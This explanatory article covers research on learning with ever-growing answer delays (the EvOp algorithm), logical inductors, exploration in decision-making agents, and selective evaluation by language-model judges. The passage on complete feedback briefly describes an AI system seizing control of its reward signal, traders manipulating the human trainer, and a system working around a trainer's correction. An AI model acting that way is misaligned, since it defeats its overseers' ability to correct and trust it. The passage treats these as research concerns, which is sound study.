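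The problem lasts longer when one type of question is always slow, as with the analyst's long-range questions, because errors on rare late cases barely change the overall average. In the example where one question in a hundred takes 5,000 rounds, the forecaster can get a separate guarantee for the slow questions by treating them as their own subsequence. Each answer arrives about 50 slow questions later, so this takes about 50 copies of the learner. The bound on regret is about 0.71 per slow question after 10,000 rounds, when there have been 100 slow questions, and 0.07 after a million rounds. The bound shrinks only because the delay stays at 5,000 rounds while the number of slow questions grows. Garrabrant and colleagues say that earlier results for delays without a limit rely on strong assumptions or give only weak bounds.

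## Answers whose delay keeps growing

A forecaster can wait out any delay that has a fixed limit. If the delay grows with the number of predictions, the forecaster never catches up, however long it waits. Garrabrant and colleagues study this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. In one of their examples, a learner sees where a ball ends up in many small physics simulations and must predict where it would end up in an environment too large to simulate. With more computing power, someone could run medium-sized simulations and train the learner to predict those from the small ones. The learner could then try to predict large simulations from medium ones.

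The paper came out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, on how to assign probabilities to claims that someone could check by computing but hasn't. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of choosing the faster of two sorting programs for a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster, but by then the data would already be sorted. One sensible approach is to give a claim a probability of 90% if 90% of similar claims were true, although it can be hard to decide which claims are similar.

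The result of a computation is already fixed, so it is unclear what the correct probability is for someone who hasn't run it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by letting chance produce the outcomes, so that correct probabilities exist.

### Coins that last ten times longer

In the main example, a fair coin decides the outcome of the first round. A second coin decides the next ten rounds, a third the next hundred, and so on. Nobody sees how a coin landed until the last round it decides is over.

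| Coin | Rounds | Predictions | Share of all rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2–11 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 12–111 | 100 | 90% |
| 4 | 112–1,111 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,112–11,111 | 10,000 | 90% |

The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 per round. A gambler who always gives heads 100% loses either 0 or 1 per round, and 0.5 on average. But if the fifth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 1,111 in total, even if all four earlier coins landed tails, while the 50% forecaster has lost about 2,778. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler has lost at least 10,000. So the gambler's total loss is much lower than the forecaster's after about half the coins and much higher after the others.

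If we add a second gambler who always gives tails 100%, no forecaster's average regret can tend to zero. A forecaster has seen nothing that helps it predict the current coin, so its expected loss is at least 0.25 per round. One of the two gamblers was right about the latest coin, so that gambler can have lost only on earlier coins, which account for less than a tenth of the rounds. After every coin, the expected regret is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 per round.

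Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers an earlier version of the paper. One reviewer doubted this argument, believing that the 50% forecaster's expected regret does vanish. The disagreement comes from two definitions of expected regret. If we choose the rival before the coins land, each gambler has an expected loss of 0.5 per round, and the 50% forecaster has no expected regret. Garrabrant and colleagues use the usual definition, which chooses the best rival afterwards, so even a forecaster who does everything right fails by their measure.

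The problem comes from both the growing delay and the long runs of rounds that all depend on one unseen toss. The gamblers benefit from those runs. If a new coin decided every round, both gamblers would lose about 0.5 per round and soon fall far behind the 50% forecaster, however late the answers came. The milder results for random outcomes, which *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarizes, don't apply here because they assume each round's losses are drawn independently from the same distribution.

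Computations could produce similar runs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a large physics simulation in which the same chaotic subsystem appears many times. A forecaster who makes an extreme guess about the subsystem is then right or wrong about every copy at once.

### Changing the weights doesn't help

Many online learning methods give each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its losses, then average the forecasts using those weights. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers asked why this standard approach wouldn't be enough. Suppose each weight is e^(−0.01 × total loss). If the fifth coin lands heads, the heads gambler's weight is at least 17 million times the 50% forecaster's. The method will then assign heads a probability of almost 100% for the next 100,000 rounds, with an expected loss of about 0.5 per round instead of the 50% forecaster's 0.25.

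Counting later rounds less helps only if the coins' runs don't grow too fast for the chosen weights. If the loss in round n has a weight of 1/(10n), each coin after the first few has a total weight of about 0.23, no matter how many rounds it lasts, so the gamblers' lucky runs no longer dominate. But if the kth coin lasts 10^(10^k) rounds, the first three coins have total weights of about 2.4, 21 and 207, and the latest coin again outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Weights that shrink faster would fail on even longer runs. Someone who knew the environment could choose suitable weights, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider this little better than telling the learner which forecaster is optimal.

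### How EvOp compares forecasters

Their algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), makes each long run count only once. It starts with a numbered, possibly infinite list of forecasters f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which may abstain in some rounds.

To compare fᵢ with fⱼ, EvOp goes through the rounds in order until it finds one where their predictions differ by more than 1/m, for some whole number m. It skips all further rounds until that round's answer arrives, then looks for the next disagreement. The selected rounds therefore form an independent subsequence. In the coin example, this gives at most one test per coin.

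EvOp then adds up the difference in losses over the selected rounds:

score(i, j, m) = Σ (Lᵢ − Lⱼ − ρε/(2m²))

A low score favours fᵢ. The constant ρ describes how strongly the loss function curves and equals 2 for squared error, while ε can be any number between 0 and 1. The last term gives fᵢ a small advantage on every test, so a rival that needs more tests must beat fᵢ by a larger total margin.

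Finally, EvOp works out each forecaster's worst score against any rival:

worst(i) = max over j and m of [ i − j − m + score(i, j, m) ]

EvOp copies the current prediction of the forecaster whose worst score is lowest. The i in this formula favours forecasters near the top of the list. Subtracting j and m means that a rival needs more evidence if it is far down the list or if the disagreements are small. These terms also let EvOp find the answer after a finite search, even if the list is infinite.

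Suppose the list is the heads gambler, the tails gambler and the 50% forecaster, in that order, with ε = 0.5. With m = 3, the handicap is about 0.06. Against the 50% forecaster, the heads gambler's score falls by 0.31 when a coin lands heads and rises by 0.69 when it lands tails, an average rise of 0.19 per coin. Against the heads gambler, the 50% forecaster's score falls by 0.31 per coin on average. The gamblers' scores therefore grow without limit, while the 50% forecaster's worst score doesn't.

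Before any tests, the three worst scores are 0, 1 and 2, so EvOp copies the heads gambler. It takes a very long time to switch. The comparison that can make it switch starts at 1 − 3 − 3 = −5 and has to rise above 2. It rises by 0.19 per coin, so this takes about 36 coins, and by then the number of rounds is a 36-digit number made up entirely of 1s.

### The theorem and its conditions

A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if it meets two conditions. Whenever it makes a prediction, that prediction must minimize the expected loss given everything observed so far. The answer to everything it predicts must also arrive eventually, with probability 1. Theorem 1 states that if the list contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster f that makes predictions on a subsequence s, then along s

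| L(xₙ, EvOp's prediction) − L(xₙ, f's prediction) | → 0

The forecaster f can specialize in only some of the questions. Suppose a sequence mixes coin tosses with questions that no forecaster on the list can handle. EvOp still learns to predict the tosses if the list includes a forecaster that is optimal for them and abstains from the rest.

This is stronger than a guarantee about averages. It covers each prediction from some point on, including those whose answers are still pending.

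The proof depends on two lemmas. The first is that an optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded. A rival that disagrees with an optimal forecaster on an independent subsequence is making a series of bets at unfavourable odds, and it learns the result of each bet before making the next. It may get ahead by luck, but the chance that its lead over the handicap ever exceeds a given size shrinks exponentially with that size. Subtracting j and m keeps the total chance small even with infinitely many rivals.

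The second lemma is that the worst score goes to infinity for any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with an optimal one by more than a fixed amount. With squared error, a prediction that differs from the correct probability by d adds d² to the expected loss. If d is greater than 1/m, the extra loss is more than the handicap of ε/m², so the score rises on average with each test.

Together, the lemmas prove the theorem. Only finitely many forecasters can have a worst score below the optimal forecaster's bound, because the score includes the forecaster's position on the list. If any of these keeps disagreeing with the optimal forecaster, its score eventually exceeds the bound. EvOp then chooses among forecasters whose predictions converge to the optimal ones.

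One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in the earlier proofs of both lemmas but suspected they could be fixed. The later version adopts one suggested fix, bounding the probability separately for each possible number of tests. The proof of the first lemma still contains a slip, because it treats a factor that grows like m² as largest at m = 1. But that factor multiplies terms that shrink exponentially in m, so the sum is still finite and the lemma still holds.

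The theorem's strictest condition is that the list must include an optimal forecaster. Suppose the best forecaster on the list always predicts 55% for the coins. Its expected loss is 0.2525 per round, close to the optimal 0.25, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Garrabrant and colleagues left it to future research to find a method that does as well as the best available forecaster.

Another reviewer argued that this condition assumes away most of the difficulty. In effect, it assumes that the same predictor does well on both short and long computations, and EvOp's record cannot confirm this bridging assumption at any particular time. For example, one forecaster might give heads a 50% chance on the first six coins and 100% from then on. After 111,111 rounds, its record is identical to that of a forecaster that always gives 50%. If the first forecaster comes earlier on the list,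 EvOp may copy it for the next million rounds before receiving any answer that could distinguish the two. The theorem allows this because it only concerns what happens eventually.

The condition that answers must arrive is also practical, because if EvOp selected a round whose answer never came, that comparison would never finish. An optimal forecaster avoids this by abstaining from questions that will never have an answer. For computations, that means predicting only programs that will finish, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will.

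### How long convergence takes

Garrabrant and colleagues also bound how long EvOp takes to settle on the optimal forecaster. The bound assumes a finite list of forecasters who predict in every round and never stop disagreeing. Let g(t) be a round by which the answer to round t has arrived, and let h(t) be a round by which each rival has disagreed with the optimal forecaster again after round t. Each test requires waiting for an answer and then for a new disagreement, so if one test starts in round t, the next can start by round h(g(t)). If p is the acceptable chance of failure, the number of tests needed is proportional to log(1/p). Applying h(g(·)) that many times, starting at 1, gives the bound on the time needed.

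The following table shows the time by which EvOp has completed each test if the forecasters disagree in every round, so that h(t) = t + 1:

| Tests | g(t) = t + 99 | g(t) = 10t | g(t) = 2ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 201 | 111 | 9 |
| 3 | 301 | 1,111 | 513 |
| 4 | 401 | 11,111 | about 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

With squared error, ε = 0.5 and m = 3, the proof needs about 5,400 tests, far more than four, to guarantee at most a 5% chance that a gambler's score is still low. That takes about 540,000 rounds if the delay is constant. If the delay grows as in the middle column, the number of rounds has more than 5,000 digits.

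The paper says that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." If the outcomes come from running every possible program, g is infinite because some programs never finish, so there is no bound. The paper describes EvOp as a first step, not a practical algorithm. It says better bounds are possible under simplifying assumptions, but leaves open which assumptions suit ever-growing delays.

### What later work changes

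One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers pointed out that existing methods already handled delays that grow without limit, if they grow slowly enough. For example, if the answer to round t takes √t rounds to arrive, the bound based on total delay, ignoring constant factors, is about 0.08 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.008 after 100 million. In the coin example, 90% of all predictions are pending at the end of each coin, and the same bound stays at about 0.64 per round.

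Later papers mostly address the easier case. *Online Nonsubmodular Minimization with Delayed Costs* (2022) allows unbounded delays but assumes that they grow more slowly than t^γ for some γ below 1. Hsieh and colleagues' method adapts to the delays without assuming any limit on them, and *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) does not require the learner to know the total delay or the number of rounds in advance. But both bounds still depend on how many answers are missing, and no method can get below 0.15 per round on the coins. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles late answers with copies of its method that take turns, which again requires a limit on the delay.

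*An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) studies learners who see only the loss of the option they chose, sometimes after a long delay. Its refined bound can exclude any set of rounds from the total delay, but each excluded round adds at most 1 to the bound. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rounds have a delay of 5,000 and the rest have none. Ignoring constants, counting these delays adds about 590 to the bound for a choice between two options, while excluding them adds only 100. The average guarantee improves because it allows the learner to be completely wrong in all 100 delayed rounds.

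Other research weakens the requirement for a complete optimal forecaster. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts the methods behind logical inductors to sequences of random observations. But its forecaster receives each observation before making the next forecast, so the paper doesn't solve the problem of growing delays.

### Randomness for limited predictors

Garrabrant and colleagues originally wanted to predict computations, whose results are not random. For their proof to carry over, the results must at least look random to every forecaster on the list. Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random if it passes every computable test that a truly random sequence would pass with probability 1. Both lemmas hold for such sequences, but this is of little use. No computable forecaster can do better than 50% on a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair bits, and the digits of π are not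 random in this sense, because a program can compute them.

The researchers needed a definition of randomness relative to limited predictors, such as those that run in polynomial time, but knew of no satisfactory one. A polynomial-time predictor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers have a related concept, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) contrasts with Martin-Löf's. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random input into a longer output that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from a random sequence. But this describes the outputs of a generator with a random input, whereas π has only one sequence of digits.

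Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues defined pseudorandomness for single sequences in *Logical Induction*. A sequence of claims is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true claims tends to p under every weighting in a chosen class, such as those a limited reasoner can generate. To allow for late answers, they use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n), and consider only weightings whose total weight between those two days never exceeds some constant. A long run of claims that share one unknown answer then can't dominate the test, just as it can't dominate EvOp's scores. Under this definition, a sequence of claims about π can count as pseudorandom with frequency 50% even if ever-longer runs of claims share the same answer.

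## Logical induction where answers come late or never

Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction* that logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, are unbiased on subsequences whose earlier answers arrive in time. Several other theorems in the paper hold no matter how late the answers arrive.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a logical inductor as a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability assigned to the sentence that day. A theorem prover publishes new proofs daily, and traders, which are polynomial-time programs, buy and sell at the market's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't, counting every outcome that the published proofs haven't ruled out. A logical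 inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

### Theorems whose proofs come very late

Suppose a fast program lists one provable sentence a day, but the proof of the nth sentence doesn't appear until day 10ⁿ. By the Provability Induction theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1, however late the proofs come. If all the sentences are disprovable, the price approaches $0.

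If the theorem failed, the price on day n would repeatedly fall below some level, such as 90 cents. A trader could buy one share when this happened, wait for the proof, collect $1 and look for the next cheap sentence. By reusing its stake, it would earn at least 10 cents each time without risking more than $1.

The trader may have to wait a very long time. If every price is 90 cents, it buys the first sentence on day 1 and collects on day 10, then buys the tenth sentence and collects on day 10 billion. The third sentence it buys is proved on a day whose number has 10 billion zeros, bringing its total profit to 30 cents. Cleverer traders could profit faster, but the argument only requires that profits grow without limit. The trader sees very few of the answers, but these are enough because all the answers are the same.

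Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could begin to trust new ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

The theorem justifies this trust because its premise includes the bridging assumption that every claim is provable. Hardy could not have learned that from the claims he had checked. If Ramanujan had been right about every claim that could be settled quickly and wrong about the rest, his record would have looked perfect to Hardy until the first long disproof. A logical inductor would eventually correct such a mistake, but the theorem doesn't limit how many sentences it would get wrong first. Even if someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor.

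### Prices that anticipate later prices

Preemptive Learning compares the price of a sentence on day n with the prices that the same market will give it later. If Pₘ(φₙ) is the price of the nth sentence on day m, then

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf sup Pₘ(φₙ)

where the supremum, or sup, is taken over all days m from day n onwards, and lim inf is the lowest level that a sequence keeps coming back to. So if every sentence will reach a price of at least p at some point from day n onwards, its price on day n will be at least p, apart from an error that tends to zero. Otherwise a trader could keep buying early and selling at the higher price. A matching result covers prices that will fall. Provability Induction follows from Preemptive Learning, because the price of every provable sentence eventually approaches $1.

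The theorem also applies when the answers vary. Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digits' positions grow so fast that nobody could write out the fourth position in full. If each sentence's price will spend some time at 10 cents before the digit is known, the nth sentence's price will already be close to 10 cents on day n. Preemptive Learning shows only that the market's early prices are close to its later ones, not that 10% is the right probability.

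Affine Coherence concerns logical relationships between sentences. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the market prices each possible output at 30 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and the three shares will be worth a total of $1 whichever output is correct. To avoid exploitation, the market must have prices whose total approaches $1, even if the program takes a very long time to finish.

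The general theorem covers any sequence of weighted sums of sentences that a fast program can list, if the total size of the weights stays bounded. If the nth sum is at least b in every logically consistent case, its price on day n will also be at least b, apart from an error that tends to zero. The same is true if b is instead a lower bound on the sums' eventual market prices.

A forecaster can satisfy these constraints without knowing the answers. In one of the paper's examples, exactly three out of every seven sentences are true, so the seven probabilities must approach a total of 3. A forecaster who gave 100% to three false sentences and 0% to the rest would satisfy this constraint but be wrong about six of the seven.

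### Answers that look random

When no fast program can predict which sentences in a list are true, the best available forecast for each sentence is often the overall frequency of truth. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list pseudorandom if every weighting generated by a polynomial-time program gives the same frequency p, even if the program uses the market's prices. They proved that for such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, if Ramanujan had been wrong about one claim in a hundred, with no pattern that such a program could find, the price of his latest claim would approach 99 cents.

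A stronger version of the theorem requires the frequency to be p only under what the paper calls patient weightings, which are limited by a deferral function. The frequency can also vary from day to day.

This version can handle runs like those in the coin example, except that one very late digit of π decides each run instead of a coin. Because the latest run always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, a forecaster who always says 50% has a bias of about 0.4 or more, in one direction or the other, after every run. But if half the answers are true under every patient weighting, the market's price approaches 50 cents for all the sentences, despite its very poor overall record.

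Patient tests skip almost every sentence, but they can still determine the price of all of them. Suppose the price were below 40 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of these days, wait for the answer, and then repeat. Its purchases would form a patient selection, so about half would pay $1, giving an average profit of at least 10 cents. The price can therefore be that far off on only finitely many days, and the same argument works for any other margin.

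As with Provability Induction, the guarantee depends heavily on its premise, which requires the frequency to be the same in every patient selection, including among answers nobody has seen yet. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that very late digits of π meet this requirement.

| Result | Premise about the sentences | Conclusion for the nth sentence on day n | Must every sentence be provable or disprovable? |
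|---|---|---|---|
| Provability Induction | All are provable | The price approaches $1 | Yes |
| Preemptive Learning | Each price will reach at least p on day n or later | The price is at least about p | No |
| Affine Coherence | A weighted sum is at least b in every consistent case | The price of the sum is at least about b | No |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | Every suitable weighting finds frequency p | The price approaches p | Yes |

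All four results also require a fast program that can list the sentences. None of them limits how long the prices take to converge.

### No general deadline for convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can compute such a limit for every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price was still too low. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because the price then settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory that can describe computations, so the supposed program can't exist.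 A particular list of sentences might still have a useful limit.

According to a later forum post, *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors over Other Complexity Classes*, an ordinary logical inductor also works as one with exponential-time traders if we look at it only on days 2^(2ⁿ), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on. The same market can therefore learn more complicated patterns, but its prices may take far longer to reflect them.

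Two logical inductors can also give different probabilities to the same sentence on the same day. In *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*, the nth sentence is true exactly when a certain market prices it below 50 cents on day n. That market's price approaches 50 cents. A second market's traders have enough time to calculate the first market's prices, so its price approaches $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false. Both markets are logical inductors, so the probability that a logical inductor converges to can depend on how much computing time its traders have.

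### Sentences that can never be settled

Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms that the theorem prover uses. Coherence still applies to them, because traders can enforce it without learning whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten shares of another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody can prove which one is true.

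Logical inductors are also non-dogmatic, meaning that the price of a sentence that can never be settled doesn't converge to zero or $1. If it fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Ten shares would be worth $10 if the sentence were true, and no proof would ever rule this out. The trader might never receive any money, but possible gains count under the definition of exploitation.

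*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* uses similar gains to show that a market fixed at a logical inductor's limiting prices would not be a logical inductor. The post considers mutually exclusive sentences that can't be settled, arranged in a tree that doubles in width at each level. At level 20 there are about a million sentences whose prices add up to $1, so $1 buys at least a million shares of the cheapest one. A trader who sells its previous shares and tries a new sentence each day never has more than $1 at risk, but its possible gains are unlimited. The post suggests that the definition of a logical inductor may be too strict in counting such gains, and distinguishes this part of the definition from the ban on guaranteed profits.

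Probabilities can be coherent and non-dogmatic without being accurate. Giving a sentence 1% and its negation 99% is coherent, and so is the reverse. The paper's lower bound on the limiting price's distance from zero or $1 shrinks exponentially with the sentence's complexity. For a sentence with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 10⁻³⁰ times an unspecified constant.

A logical inductor's probability can stay permanently wrong even for a question that has a definite answer. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor based on it comes to assign a probability near 100% to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols, or 2ⁿ symbols, or any other number that a program can compute from n. But its probability for the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges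 to something less than 100%. If the general claim is true, as most mathematicians believe, that shortfall is a permanent error, and the theorems put no useful limit on its size.

### Bets on actions that nobody takes

Errors can also persist when every answer about what actually happened arrives promptly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between 5 points and 10 points. It uses a logical inductor to forecast its score for each option, then picks the option with the higher forecast.

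Suppose a trader has most of the market's money and uses it to keep the forecast for choosing 5 at the correct value of 5 points and the forecast for choosing 10 at, say, 1 point. The agent therefore chooses 5. The trader's bets about choosing 10 are void unless the agent chooses 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round. The forecast for choosing 10 stays wrong by 9 points forever, although the market satisfies the definition of a logical inductor.

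A bank that refuses a whole group of loan applicants can keep making a wrong forecast about them in the same way. For logical inductors, this is part of a wider problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that probabilities conditional on a false mathematical sentence will be reasonable.

A comment on the forum post points out that a logical inductor could avoid this particular mistake if it always gave proven sentences a probability of 1, because the payoff for choosing 10 is easy to prove, but the example represents harder decisions where no such proof is available. Another commenter suggests funding other traders to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. But the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent chooses 10, so expecting this to happen sometimes is not enough. The example also assumes the worst case, in which a harmful trader starts with most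 of the money, and the discussion does not establish how often real systems would have a similar problem.

### Occasional trials

The agent can fix the forecast by occasionally trying each action, whatever the market predicts. If it does this with a small fixed probability, the trader eventually runs out of money and the agent chooses 10 in all but a small share of rounds, though it never stops making deliberate mistakes.

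*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, lets the probability of a trial shrink from round to round. If the probability is 1/n in round n, the agent makes about 14 trials on average in the first million rounds, and the expected number keeps growing without limit. If it is 1/2ⁿ, the agent makes only one trial on average over all rounds, and a wealthy trader could survive so few.

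Even a trial rate of 1/n can be exploited. If the trader interferes only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of trials in those rounds is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The post therefore gives a positive weight to every infinite set of rounds that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If a set has weight w, the agent makes a trial with probability at least w/k in the kth round of that set. The overall trial rate still tends to zero, but the expected number of trials grows without limit in every such set. It can grow very slowly. For a set with a weight of one in a million, these minimum probabilities don't add up to one expected trial until k has about 434,000 digits.

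The agent chooses its trial rounds by a computation that only looks random, so the claim that the trials never stop needs a proof. The obvious proof, as *A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* (2018) explains, uses a trader that bets against a trial in each round. If the trials stopped, this trader would win about 1/n dollars in round n, and its winnings would grow without limit.

But if it finds out late whether a trial took place, it must either risk unlimited losses or wait before betting again. If it can bet only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, its total winnings can't exceed $1.11. An update to the post solves this by assuming that some subsequence of rounds has timely answers, the same condition as in the unbiasedness guarantee. The trials then continue forever on that subsequence, and so also in any set of rounds that contains it.

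Trials are less suitable when mistakes have lasting effects. *Density Zero Exploration* notes that an agent should never try an action that would destroy everything of value, but its method requires trying every action infinitely many times.

A trial can also have different results from a deliberate choice. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) discusses a troll who blows up a bridge whenever an agent crosses it at random, so the agent's trials reveal nothing about crossing on purpose. *Two Major Obstacles* gives an example in which the agent gets a large bonus if a predictor expects it to choose 5. The predictor can't tell when a trial will happen, so a trial doesn't affect the bonus, and choosing 10 always looks better in the trials. The agent learns to choose 10 and misses the bonus. Using trials to judge deliberate choices therefore requires assuming that the two have the same effects.

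### Letting a trainer correct any price

Another proposal, complete feedback, lets a human trainer add any trader to the market and so influence every price, including those of sentences that no proof or observation will settle. A new trader can cancel out an existing one by making the opposite trades. With partial feedback, only some sentences receive answers, and the system uses the unanswered sentences to help predict the answered ones. Partial feedback can't rule out every harmful hypothesis. For example, a system trained with rewards might predict that it will get a high reward by taking control of the reward signal, and its record so far might fit this prediction as well as the intended one.

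The proposal presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for people to be able to correct an AI system, because the trainer would still have to recognize traders that gain influence by manipulating people. In the discussion that followed, one reader asked for the mathematics, and the proposer agreed that the idea needed a fuller explanation.

A more substantial objection is that the trainer's corrections may conflict with the system's training. If a trainer inserts a false belief into a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors, the system may find a way around the correction. The critic saw no such conflict when any of several predictions would come true if the system made it. For example, a system that acts on its own forecasts will be right whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, so the trainer can choose either prediction without increasing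 the system's errors.

In the example with 5 and 10 points, a trainer could add a trader who raises the forecast for choosing 10. The agent would then choose 10, and the wealthy trader would lose its bets. If a sentence can never be settled, nobody can ever check whether the trainer's trader or its opponent was right, so the correction is only as accurate as the trainer's judgement.

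## Selective evaluation: guarantees on the cases a judge accepts

Selective prediction lets a predictor decline the cases it is unsure about so that its error rate on the rest stays within a limit. People only need to label one sample of cases, before the system goes into use. The guarantee can therefore cover cases that nobody will ever check, provided they come from the same population as the sample.

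### Declining the doubtful cases

C. K. Chow studied this option in 1957 and 1970, in work on machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule compares the penalty for a refusal with the penalty for an error. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The machine would need to know the true probabilities to apply the rule exactly.

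Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, don't need these probabilities or the costs. They start with a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence. The classifier answers when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise says "don't know". Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

selective risk = errors among accepted cases / accepted cases

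In the weather example, "coverage" instead meant how often a range contained the true value. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) separates guarantees that a set usually contains the right answer from guarantees that limit the error rate of single answers, because the first kind doesn't imply the second.

Suppose a judge has to say which of two answers is better in 1,000 labelled cases, and it gets 180 of them wrong. The table shows what happens if it rules only when its confidence reaches a given threshold:

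| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Error rate, accepted | Error rate, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 20% | 4 | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 350 | 35% | 11 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| 85% | 500 | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| 70% | 750 | 75% | 72 | 9.6% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100% | 180 | 18.0% | – |

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces it to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. A user can set a maximum error rate and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate. The quality of the trade-off depends on the confidence score. If the judge's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the error rate would be about 18% at every threshold.

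Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on image classifiers, allowing a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed a set limit. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. With a 2% error limit, one classifier could accept about 59% of the images. On CIFAR-100, which was harder for their classifier, it could accept only 21% under the same limit.

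### What 25 errors in 500 cases prove

At the 85% threshold, the judge made 25 errors in 500 accepted cases. Its true error rate could be higher than 5%, because the sample might have been lucky. To get an upper bound, we look for the error rate R at which a sample this good would be unlikely:

Σ C(500, j) · Rʲ · (1 − R)⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, 1, …, 25

Here C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 500, and δ is the acceptable chance of being misled. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 6.5%. If the true error rate were higher than that, there would be less than a 10% chance of seeing 25 errors or fewer. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6.9%. The bound is also higher for a smaller sample with the same observed error rate. For example, five errors in 100 cases give a bound of 9.1% with δ = 0.1. Showing that the true rate is at most 5%, again with δ = 0.1, would require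 no more than 18 errors in the 500 cases.

These bounds assume a threshold chosen before looking at the labels. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good only by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds they try, which makes each test stricter.

Fixed-sequence testing tries the thresholds in a set order, starting with the highest, so it doesn't have to divide δ among them. It stops at the first threshold whose upper bound exceeds the target. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, with δ = 0.1. The bounds at the first four thresholds in the table are 4.0%, 4.7%, 6.5% and 11.1%, so the method chooses the third threshold, 85%. It rejects the fourth, 70%, even though the error rate in the sample there was only 9.6%.

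The order matters because the method can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it passes the test at the first such threshold. The probability of that is at most δ. The first test also needs at least 22 cases to show that the error rate is at most 10% at this δ, even if it finds no errors.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing to these model judges. The judge sees a question and two answers and predicts which answer most people would prefer.

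The method needs a confidence score, and the probability a model assigns to its own verdict is a poor one. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead show the model a few past choices by one human annotator and ask it to predict that person's verdict. They repeat this for up to five annotators and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence is low.

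This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points. But giving the examples random labels reduced it to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from something other than the annotators' real preferences. Asking the model several times with different examples might have made it less overconfident.

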